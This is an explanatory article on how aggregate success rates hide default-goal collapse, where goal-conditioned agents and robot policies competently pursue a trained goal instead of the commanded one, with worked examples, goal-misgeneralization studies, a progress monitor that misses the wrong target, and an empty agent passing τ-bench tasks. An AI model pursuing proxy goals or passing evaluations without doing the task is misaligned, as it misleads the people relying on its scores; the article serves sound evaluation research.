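# How aggregate success rates hide default-goal collapse in goal-conditioned agents

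## Goal-conditioned agents, default goals and success rates

A goal-conditioned agent is a program, often a robot's controller, that takes a goal as input along with its observations and is meant to reach that goal. The goal may be a pair of coordinates, an image of the desired outcome or a written instruction. Researchers usually score such an agent by its success rate, which is the fraction of episodes that end in success across a set of test goals. Some agents ignore unfamiliar goals and skilfully carry out one that made up much of their training. The success rate can stay high when this happens because it averages over all goals and doesn't show which ones the agent reached.

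### The policy, its goals and the success test

An agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s, g), which gives the probability that it takes action a in state s when the commanded goal is g. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded behaviour, lets any state serve as a goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses looser goals. In its version of the game Craftax, many states satisfy "stand next to a tree", and a single state can satisfy several goals. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor actions. The instruction is g, and the images make up most of s.

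A hypothetical delivery robot operates on a floor 20 m by 20 m. Its state is its position and sensor readings, its goal is a pair of coordinates, and its actions are wheel commands. An episode succeeds if the robot stops within 1 m of the goal. In training, 70% of the goals were at the loading dock and 30% were elsewhere on the floor.

Training and evaluation draw goals from separate distributions, which need not match. Matthews and colleagues train with every goal equally likely. Park and colleagues test on five fixed start-goal pairs per task. The delivery robot's training goals are unevenly distributed, but its evaluator might still choose test points evenly across the floor. A held-out goal is a test goal that was never commanded in that exact form during training. It can be a point 40 cm from the dock or one in the far corner.

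The success test is the rule that marks an episode as success or failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a function f_g(s) that equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise. In the paper's robot-arm tasks, it equals 1 when the object lies within a distance ε of the target. Designers set this distance, called the tolerance. The environments in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) use 5 cm for robot arms, 0.5 m for an ant-like robot in a maze and 2 m for a point moving through a spiral maze. The rule also covers timing. An OGBench episode ends in success as soon as the agent reaches the goal, whereas the delivery robot has to stop there.

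The aggregate success rate is successes divided by episodes over all test goals together. Written out goal by goal, it is a weighted average:

aggregate success rate = Σ_g (n_g / N) × p_g

Here n_g is the number of test episodes on goal g, N is the total number of episodes, and p_g is the share of episodes on g that succeeded. The weight n_g / N depends only on how often the evaluator tested g. Park and colleagues give each of their five goals the same weight. An evaluator who sampled test goals from the delivery robot's old training commands would give the dock about 70% of the weight.

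### Default-goal collapse

A default goal is a goal from training, usually a frequent one, that an agent pursues when it does not act on the goal it received. In default-goal collapse, the agent competently pursues a default goal instead of the commanded one. The collapse is full if it happens on all test goals and partial if it happens on only some. A fully collapsed delivery robot drives to the loading dock whatever coordinates it receives. A partially collapsed one might deliver correctly to places near its common destinations but drive to the dock when sent to a remote corner.

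Robot policies can collapse to a default goal almost completely or only partly. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave VLAs new but feasible instructions in scenes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. They scored each episode twice, once for the instructed task and once for the task the policy had learned in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT collapsed almost completely, completing the instructed task in 0.4% of episodes and the old training task in 78.6%. π0.5 collapsed less, completing them in 13.2% and 60.9% of episodes. Its collapse was also uneven, as it carried out 24.4% of instructions that named objects from the scene's background but only 6.9% of those that named objects absent from its fine-tuning.

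If an agent heads for the commanded goal but doesn't reach it, the problem is instead a lack of skill. On the background-object tasks, for instance, the policy π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and completed the task in 34.4%.

Other tests on LIBERO scenes gave similar results. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the evaluators changed the target object in both the instruction and the success test, but the models still performed the original action on the original object in nearly all episodes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a trial in which a meaningless string of letters replaced the instruction. The robot arm still picked up the salad dressing and moved toward the basket on nearly the same path as before.

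A collapsed agent can still respond to its instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) requested a different object in an unchanged scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of their six VLAs went to the location for the scene's original task. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the requested object had stood in training, although it now stood elsewhere. The default for these three policies depends on the command, so a new instruction changes the movement, but the gripper still misses the object. An evaluator who checks only that behaviour changes with the goal would pass these policies.

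### Goal misgeneralization

Default-goal collapse belongs to a wider class of failures called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate such failures experimentally, in agents trained through rewards. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often skipping the coin.

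Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skill, and there must be a proxy, meaning another aim that goes along with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. In CoinRun, the proxy was "go right", and placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task. Otherwise, the paper classes the error as a failure of capability. This condition is sensible but hard to check because it requires more training. Default-goal collapse requires only that the agent competently carried out a trained goal other than the commanded one.

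The CoinRun agent received no goal as an input, and its designers expressed their intention only through the reward. A goal-conditioned agent is told its goal explicitly, so an evaluator can compare the command with where the agent ended up. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment between these cases, where explicit conditioning could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no reason that the researchers could find.

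In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found a more consistent pattern in which wrong goals agents pursue. They trained 108 agents in mazes to find an object of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a goal for each stage, and then offered every agent pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. A default goal may therefore come from an earlier stage of training than the one an evaluator has records for.

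### Why training can produce a default

Training rewards the right action whether or not the policy used the goal to choose it. Suppose a robot's operators record repeated demonstrations of one task in one scene, then move to a different scene and task. A policy that uses only the scene then fits the data about as well as one that also uses the instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put this as an inequality:

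I(goal; action | scene) ≤ H(goal | scene)

The conditional entropy H(goal | scene) measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about the goal remains after seeing the scene. The conditional mutual information I(goal; action | scene) measures how much also seeing the action reduces that uncertainty. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much knowing the goal helps to predict the action, given the scene. The reduction cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, so I(goal; action | scene) ≤ H(goal | scene).

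If a scene with a cabinet is paired with "open the cabinet" in 99 of 100 demonstrations and with one other instruction in the remaining demonstration, H(goal | scene) is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. With the 99-to-1 split, the instruction can add at most 0.08 bits of information about the action, so a learner loses little by ignoring it. Lian and colleagues argue that much robot data is similarly lopsided. Policies they trained without instructions did nearly as well as instructed ones when the scene determined the task.

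The bound is an upper limit and a property of the data. Where it is near zero, the policy cannot learn from those data to depend on its goal. However, a VLA starts from a vision-language model that already connects words with objects, and some of that ability can survive. Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which the instruction affects π0.5's movements, one through the image and one directly from words to actions. They moved the requested object and counted how often the gripper closed on it. The unmodified policy reached it in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. When every object is in its training position, both routes lead the gripper to the same place, so success rates in those scenes cannot be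 used to tell which route controls the movement.

Fang and colleagues found evidence that the scene itself can trigger the default goal. When they removed the object of the old training task and kept the new instructions, average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%.

The bound does not predict collapse for the delivery robot. If the floor looks the same whatever the destination, the robot has at least 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the goal, because it can't tell whether the next command will name the dock. The command therefore adds plenty of information. But a robot that always drives to the dock is already right on 70% of its training commands, and each rare destination contributes little to the training average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows theoretically that training that comes close to the best average reward can still end in goal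 misgeneralization. In the same analysis, minimizing worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable result, rules it out, though practical methods do not always find a policy that does this.

### Relabelled goals and goal sensitivity

A common training technique can also weaken the influence of the goal. Hindsight relabelling treats a state that the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who introduced it, give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have been good if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can store it as a success for that other target. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. The gain can be large. On a puzzle that asks for a target pattern of n bits, a standard algorithm handled up to 13 bits without relabelling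 and up to 50 with it. Relabelling also means that an agent trains on many goals that nobody commanded.

The relabelled goal can be a state from the next moment or from much later in the same recording. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, varied that distance. To separate the difficulty of reaching distant goals from the quality of the policy, they used a perfect planner to split each test task into subgoals at a fixed distance and gave these to the policy one at a time. Policies trained by behavioural cloning (imitating recorded actions) were much worse at reaching even nearby subgoals when their training goals had been distant. The drop was smaller for policies trained by RL.

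The researchers also measured goal sensitivity, which is how much the chosen action changes when the goal input changes slightly, relative to how much it changes when the state changes slightly. Training on more distant goals lowered this sensitivity at every distance they tested, for both kinds of policy.

Their explanation is again about information. An action affects the next state, which affects the one after, so a later state carries no more information about the action than an earlier one does, and strictly less when different paths merge. A robot can put three cubes in their places in six different orders, and the finished arrangement doesn't show which cube it should pick up now. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on how far a goal-conditioned policy can differ from the goal-agnostic one, which follows the actions recorded in a given state regardless of the goal. For a cloned policy,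 the limit is the mutual information between action and goal, given the state. RL adds a second term, the spread in estimated value between the available actions, which also shrinks with distance to the goal.

Goal distance only partly explains performance. Relabelling that reaches far ahead but still favours near goals often kept performance high, while mixing in unrelated states as goals hurt every algorithm. The sensitivity measure is also local and does not estimate mutual information directly. Still, sensitivity seems to affect performance rather than just reflect it. When Zhou and colleagues trained a policy to match how a short-distance policy responds to its surroundings, the trained policy also became more sensitive to the goal, and its success on a three-cube task rose from 4% to 30%.

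They measured sensitivity and success, so a default goal is an inference from their result, though a small one. As the goal loses influence, a policy increasingly takes the usual action for its state, and in recordings of the delivery robot that action leads to the loading dock.

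## How one average hides a collapsed agent

Suppose the delivery robot's evaluator draws test goals from the old training commands, so 70% of them name the loading dock. A fully collapsed robot reaches the dock 95% of the time whatever the command, so it succeeds in 66.5% of episodes. A second robot always heads for the commanded point but reaches it only 65% of the time, wherever it is. The collapsed robot therefore has a slightly higher aggregate success rate, even though it ignores its commands.

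### Splitting the average

The result depends on which test goals the default behaviour satisfies. A robot that always stops at the dock passes when the command names the dock or a point 40 cm away, which is well within the tolerance, but fails when the command names the far corner. The far corner is therefore a distinguishing goal, meaning a test goal that the default behaviour fails, so an agent must do something else to pass.

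Let w be the share of test goals that the default behaviour satisfies. The aggregate success rate S is then

S = w × s(near) + (1 − w) × s(far)

Here s(near) is the agent's success rate on goals that the default satisfies, and s(far) is its success rate on distinguishing goals. The labels suit a robot moving across a floor, but for a robot arm, a "far" goal may be an object a few centimetres from the usual one.

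If all the goals away from the dock are distinguishing, the collapsed robot scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.665. The clumsy one scores 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.65.

A reader who sees only S has one equation and two unknown rates. With w = 0.7, a score of 66.5% fits a robot that never reaches a distinguishing goal. It also fits a robot that reaches every distinguishing goal but only 52% of the others. Knowing w helps a little. Since s(near) can't exceed 1,

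s(far) ≥ (S − w) / (1 − w)

With w = 0.7, a score of 91% means the agent succeeded on at least 70% of the distinguishing goals. An agent can score up to 70% without succeeding on any of them.

The value of w depends on the test set as well as on the agent's default. If the evaluator spread the test goals evenly over the 400 square metres of floor, less than 1% of them would be within 1 m of the dock. The collapsed robot would score below 1%, even though its behaviour had not changed.

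### The most that ignoring the goal can cost

Take an agent that tries to follow every goal, and imagine a fully collapsed copy of it. The copy does just as well as the original on the goals that the default satisfies, so s(near) stays the same. On the distinguishing goals its success rate is zero. The average therefore falls by

(1 − w) × s(far)

where s(far) is the original agent's rate. That rate is at most 1, so ignoring the goal can lower the average by no more than 1 − w, the share of distinguishing goals.

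If 5% of test goals are distinguishing, a full collapse lowers the average success rate by at most 5 percentage points. The drop is 4 points if the original agent succeeded on 80% of those goals. A partial collapse that affects a fifth of the distinguishing goals lowers the average by at most 1 point. Chance or slightly worse motor control could easily cause a drop of that size.

The derivation assumes that the copy is no better at the default than the original. If the copy is better, the average falls by less and may rise, as the two delivery robots show.

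### The same arithmetic in training

Training averages over goals too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the same arithmetic to prove that an agent can earn a near-best average reward and still misgeneralize its goal. The theorem concerns agents that learn from reward across many levels, which are individual versions of an environment, such as mazes with different walls. It involves two goals, a true goal that the designers reward and a proxy goal. Every policy has an expected return under each goal, which is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less.

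The researchers classify levels by what happens to a policy that pursues the proxy as well as possible:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C.

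When C = 0, every level belongs to one of the two classes. Some levels belong to neither when C is larger, because pursuing the proxy there causes a nonzero loss of at most C.

A share α of training levels is C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share is β, which is larger than α. Rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorem applies to any policy whose average training return is within ε of the best.

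Write V for the return under the true goal, V′ for the return under the proxy goal and V* and V′* for the best achievable values of each. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which

V(π; training) ≥ V*(training) − ε

V′(π; deployment) = V′*(deployment)

V(π; deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC

In words, some policy looks good enough in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and does badly there by the true goal.

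The proof constructs such a policy, π, which is optimal for the proxy goal in every level. If several policies are optimal for that goal in a C-distinguishing level, π follows one that loses more than C of the true return. In training, π loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment they make up a share β, so π loses more than βC on average. If α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

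The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Which acceptable policy an agent learns depends on the learning algorithm and the network, and the researchers deliberately leave both out of the model.

The argument also applies to testing if α is the share of test goals that are distinguishing and ε is the shortfall an evaluator will tolerate. Suppose an evaluator passes any agent that scores 95% or more. If only 5% of the test goals are distinguishing, a fully collapsed agent that is perfect at its default goal will pass.

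### How rare is too rare

The researchers then measured how many distinguishing levels training needs in practice. They built three environments in which a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls:

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The proxy goal is the corner itself, and levels with the cheese elsewhere are mostly distinguishing.
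- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is the dish. Levels that separate the two are mostly distinguishing.
- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering keys is sensible. In the distinguishing levels there are 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time on them.

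These agents receive no separate command, but they can see where the cheese is. Its position works much like a goal input, which they may or may not use.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers then tested it on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator alone.

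Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, the agents misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. An evaluator who tested on the training mixture would have had trouble noticing the misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner with 1% distinguishing levels, for example, failing all of those levels would lower the average return by at most 0.01.

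The threshold depends on the training setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish six times in the agent's observations and the cheese only once, to make the proxy easier to learn. When they encoded both once, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the failure gradually disappeared after the first 200 million steps, which fits the theorem if more training means a smaller ε. At lower shares, continuing to 1,500 million steps brought diminishing returns.

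Methods that aim to minimize worst-case regret did better, mostly because they trained the agent on a higher share of distinguishing levels than the underlying mixture contained. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mixture.

A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent was lost or incompetent, so the researchers made two further measurements. On non-distinguishing levels, agents in both cheese environments earned high returns whatever their training mixture. Agents in Keys and Chests did too, unless they had trained only on distinguishing levels. The researchers also scored behaviour on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward. Proxy scores were high where true scores were low, so the mouse could still navigate but was heading for the corner or the dish. The evidence is less direct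 for Keys and Chests, where the proxy is hard to define and the researchers instead counted the keys the mouse carried.

In roughly 7% of levels from the distinguishing generator for Cheese in the Corner, random walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so even a perfect agent can't succeed on every level. The fairest ceiling is therefore the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels. An average over distinguishing levels can also hide failures. In one maze with fixed walls and a fixed start, the researchers tried 122 cheese positions one at a time. Some agents did well on most of the maze but missed the cheese in certain spots.

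### Standard tasks and new instructions in LIBERO

Robot benchmarks can unintentionally have very few distinguishing goals. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the scene layout usually identifies the task in three of LIBERO's four standard suites. A policy that performs the usual task in each scene can therefore pass most of these tests, and some policies keep much of their score when given no instruction.

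The new instructions that Fang and colleagues gave VLAs in LIBERO scenes make up a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, which consists almost entirely of distinguishing goals. The tasks form four suites:

| Suite | Tasks | What the new instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | An object that was only background in training |
| CF-Object | 10 | A different object from the usual one |
| CF-Long | 10 | A multi-step task with new targets |
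| CF-OOD | 15 | An object absent from fine-tuning |

Each policy attempts every task 50 times, for 2,500 episodes in all. The researchers call the score for the instructed task "faithful" and the score for the old training task "biased". They measure each by success, which requires completing the task, and by grounding, which only requires the gripper to touch that task's object. Faithful and biased grounding can add up to more than 100% because the arm may touch both objects in one episode.

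The next table compares the success rates with those on the standard tasks. Its last column gives the calculated score for a hypothetical test set of 90% standard tasks and 10% new ones.

| Policy | Standard tasks | New task, as instructed | Old training task instead | Nine-to-one mixture (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 87.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 88.5% |
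| π0 | 94.2% | 9.6% | 45.0% | 85.7% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the mixture's average success rate is 0.9 × 97.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 87.4%. A policy that handled new instructions as well as old ones would score 97.1%, so almost complete failure on the new tasks lowers the average by less than 10 points. Someone who saw only the 87.4% would probably conclude that the policy was good and needed minor improvement.

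Averaging within LIBERO-CF causes a milder version of the same problem. The overall figures give each suite equal weight, although the suites differ in size. Weighting every task equally would raise π0.5's figure only from 13.2% to 13.7%. The average is more misleading for X-VLA, a smaller policy that Fang and colleagues also tested. X-VLA completed 13.8% of the new tasks overall, close to the figure for π0.5, but it completed 47.6% in CF-Long and no more than 4.4% in any other suite. It also did the old training task in only 9.1% of CF-Long episodes, compared with 58.9% in CF-Spatial. Fang and colleagues conclude that these failures lie along a spectrum, and X-VLA's place on it varies widely between suites.

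### Lack of skill or a familiar object

A policy may fail a new task even when it is able to do it. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from the CF-Spatial scenes, average success doubled, and the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of episodes, up from 39.0%.

Removing the familiar object raised π0.5's success rate from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it was capable of many tasks that it had been failing. OpenVLA-OFT's rate rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%. It still failed most of the time, so the familiar object can't be the whole explanation for its failures. Removing an object also makes the scene less cluttered, which may account for some of the improvement.

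The researchers found the same pattern on a physical robot arm. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the others, then gave each instruction ten times. The robot succeeded 9 times with the middle cup, once with the left and 3 times with the right. It went for the middle cup in 8 of the 10 episodes that named the left cup and 7 of the 10 that named the right.

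With equal weights on the three instructions, the average success rate over those 30 episodes is 43%. If the evaluator instead weighted the instructions by how often they appeared in training, 20 to 1 to 1, the average for the same episodes would be 84%.

Whether a goal exposes default behaviour also depends on the success test. In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When told to put only the apple there, it often went on to add the banana. Fang and colleagues treated this as a failure to follow the instruction. A looser test that checked only for an apple on the tray would have counted the default behaviour as a success.

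### Which default the agent follows

Biased success counts only one possible default, the task trained in that scene. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completed neither the new task nor the old one in at least a quarter of episodes. In some of those episodes it presumably tried one of the two and failed, and in others it may have performed a different trained task.

Chen and colleagues separate changes that leave the familiar action valid, such as a paraphrased instruction, from changes that require a new action, such as swapped object positions or a new target. They warn that a single robustness score over both kinds can hide failure on the second. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, the policies π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 did better on every change of the first kind than on any change of the second kind within the same suite. Swapping positions or changing the target lowered success by at least 42 points compared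 with the original tasks.

The researchers also watched what π0.5 did in 381 episodes with targeted changes. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of them. This was the scene's original task in 52% of all episodes, another trained task in 15%, and occasionally a hybrid. It did what the changed task required, or nearly did, in 27%, and moved without any coherent plan in only 4%. These labels depend on human judgement, but a second annotator who labelled 117 of the episodes agreed fairly well on which behaviours were familiar.

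The 69% figure includes episodes from two changes that could leave the familiar behaviour valid: a 10 cm shift of the target and a rewording of its location. Excluding these episodes leaves 291 and raises the share of familiar behaviour to 87%.

In some episodes the agent carried out another trained task, which complicates the choice of w. An evaluator who assumes one default per scene may count a goal as distinguishing even though the agent's actual default satisfies it. If the command happens to name the task the agent has switched to, the agent will pass without having followed the command.

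### Swapping the fruit

The simplest test changes one word of the instruction. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with 500 demonstrations for each of ten tasks. In one task, the instruction names a fruit to place on a plate. They kept the scene the same but named a different fruit on the table, such as a peach instead of a pear. The policy reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes.

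The agent moved competently toward a clear target, so this is default-goal collapse and not a loss of skill. But ten episodes is a small sample. A policy that followed the new word a quarter of the time would still fail all ten episodes in about 6% of such tests.

In a companion test, the researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The policy grasped the named fruit in its new position in only 3 of 18 episodes. Reaching the right fruit but failing to grasp it counted as a failure, so the policy may have followed the instruction somewhat more often than this.

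A monitor can have the same weakness as the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a simple linear model to estimate, from the policy's internal activity, how much of the task remained. On ordinary demonstrations, it accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. When they replayed the same images with a different fruit named in the instruction, its estimates barely changed. The monitor would therefore show normal progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit.

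### Similar averages from different failures

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the default goal depends on the background. A simulated robot was instructed to put a cube on either a left or a right mat. In training, the background was always brown for the left mat and white for the right. The researchers tested all four combinations of instruction and background and recorded a "shortcut rate", the share of mismatched episodes in which the policy attempted the task paired with the background in training. By their definition, an episode can't count as both a success and a shortcut.

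π0.5 succeeded in 97% of matched episodes and 0% of mismatched ones, with a shortcut rate of 100%. Pooling the four combinations equally would give 48.5%. That looks like a robot choosing mats at random, or one that always goes left, and either of those would score about 50% if it never dropped the cube. π0.5 was doing neither. The background determined its choice completely.

SmolVLA, a smaller policy trained on the same data, succeeded in 98% of matched episodes and 5% of mismatched ones, for a pooled success rate of 51.5%. Its shortcut rate was 0%, meaning that it failed the mismatched episodes without ever attempting the task that matched the background.

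The more extreme pattern also appeared on a physical robot. Gerigk and colleagues trained a SmolVLA variant to place a cup on the left or right, with both the cup's colour and a background towel matching the side. The model succeeded in every matched episode but took the shortcut and failed in every mismatched one. When only the cup's colour matched the side in training, the same model succeeded in 57.5% of mismatched episodes and took the shortcut in 17.5%. It failed in some other way in the remaining 25%, which neither an overall average nor the shortcut rate alone would show.

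## Chance-level baselines for reaching a goal

A success rate is hard to interpret unless you know what an agent could score while ignoring its goal. The collapsed delivery robot, which always drives to the loading dock, scores 66.5%, so a score of 67% on the same test is not evidence that a robot follows commands.

A chance-level baseline is the success rate of a policy that has no access to the commanded goal. When that policy is the default behaviour, the baseline for a single goal is the goal's default pass rate. Other possible policies range from one that never moves to one trained on thousands of demonstrations. These policies can score very differently on the same test, so an evaluator usually needs more than one baseline.

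### Doing nothing

The simplest control is to send the agent's "no movement" action at every step and apply the usual success test. If an episode passes, either the starting state already satisfied the goal or the environment reached it without any movement by the agent.

How often this happens depends on how far away the goals are relative to the tolerance. If the delivery robot's test goals lie anywhere on the floor, a robot that never moves passes less than 1% of the time. If the evaluator picks goals at random within 3 m of the starting point, the same robot passes 11% of the time, because a circle with a 1 m radius has a ninth of the area of one with a 3 m radius.

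Benchmarks often use close goals, commonly by taking one frame of a recording as the start and a slightly later frame as the goal. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a planner that moves a robot toward a goal image. In nine of its ten simulated environments, the goal was 25 steps ahead and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. In the tenth, Two-Room, the goal was 100 steps ahead and the agent had 150. An episode passed as soon as the agent met the success criterion.

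The researchers also measured two controls, doing nothing and acting at random, on both these short-horizon goals and the full tasks, which the agent must complete from start to finish. Each success rate below is an average over three runs of 50 episodes.

| Environment | Short-horizon goal, no action | Short-horizon goal, random actions | Full task, no action | Full task, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
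| Two-Room | 7.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Reacher | 3.3% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Push-T | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cube, original test | 42.7% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Cube, gripper also checked | 2.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| PointMaze-Large | 6.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| Scene | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Puzzle | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToolHang | 22.7% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
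| Transport | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DrawerCleanup | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target. The original success test checked only whether the cube was within 4 cm of its position in the goal image. Because 25 steps is only 1.25 seconds of recorded motion, the arm may not have touched the cube in that time. The cube therefore started within tolerance in many episodes, and doing nothing passed 42.7% of the time. Fu and colleagues then required the gripper also to be within 4 cm of its position in the goal image, which reduced the figure to 2.7%. This correction applies only to short-horizon goals, so the full-task figures for Cube are the same in both rows.

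The full tasks are much harder to pass by accident than the short-horizon goals. Doing nothing scored zero on the full task in eight of the ten environments and at most 4.7% in the other two. In ToolHang, where the arm has to place a tool precisely, doing nothing scored 22.7% on short-horizon goals and zero on the full task. An evaluator who shortens a task therefore needs to measure the baseline again.

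The baseline should also be reported for each environment, because a low average can hide a high rate in one of them. With the original Cube test, an agent that does nothing reaches short-horizon goals 8.9% of the time on average across the ten environments. Its success rate is below that average in eight environments, but almost five times the average in Cube.

LeWM, an earlier planner that Fu and colleagues used for comparison, reached 35.4% of the ToolHang goals, but random actions reached 26.0%, so much of LeWM's apparent success there may be due to chance. In Transport, LeWM scored 2.8%, slightly less than doing nothing. The LeWAM planner scored 94.7% in ToolHang and 83.3% in Transport, so random actions or doing nothing can't explain its results.

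### An airline agent that never replies

Tests of software agents can have the same problem. In τ-bench, an AI agent handles a simulated customer-service request, which is in effect its goal, by looking up and changing records. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

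The empty agent passed because some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses these requests and leaves the records alone. τ-bench mostly scores the final state of the records, as Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Matter of TASTE*, so an agent that changes nothing passes these tasks even if it never read the request. τ-bench can also check what the agent told the customer, which could catch a silent agent, but most tasks leave this check out of the main score.

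Other researchers have since found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, and a revised version called τ-Bench Verified corrects them. The empty agent may still pass some tasks in the revised version, though. Keren and colleagues call a task valid if a program can check the outcome and the target state is right for the request. A task with an impossible request meets both conditions if its target is to leave the records unchanged, and the empty agent passes it. Rerunning the empty agent on τ-Bench Verified would show how often it still passes.

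Doing nothing only exposes goals that need no action. It reveals little about default-goal collapse, because a collapsed agent moves, and moves well.

### Acting at random

The next control draws each action at random from the allowed range, to measure how often random movement reaches the goal. In Two-Room, it succeeded in 25.3% of episodes with short-horizon goals, compared with 7.3% for doing nothing. The agent has 150 steps there and needs to meet the success criterion at only one of them. The delivery robot would gain less from random movement because it has to stop at its goal.

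The chance-level success rate depends on the time limit and on how the evaluator generates the random actions. Independent commands may cancel out and leave a robot jittering on the spot, while commands that persist for a few seconds carry it across the room.

A more serious weakness is that random actions almost never produce skilled behaviour. They scored zero on the full task in six of the ten environments. An agent that scores 60% against that zero does not necessarily follow its goal, because a policy that can grasp and place objects but ignores its instructions would also easily beat random actions. The later controls therefore keep the agent's skill and remove only the goal.

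### Choosing among k targets

If a scene contains k possible targets, an agent that picks one at random and always reaches it succeeds in 1/k of episodes. This is the most common baseline for tests that ask a robot to choose an object, because an evaluator can calculate it without running any episodes.

The figure also holds for many agents that don't choose at random. Let w_j be the share of test commands that name target j, and q_j the probability that a goal-blind agent goes for target j. If it always completes what it starts, its success rate is

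Σ_j w_j × q_j

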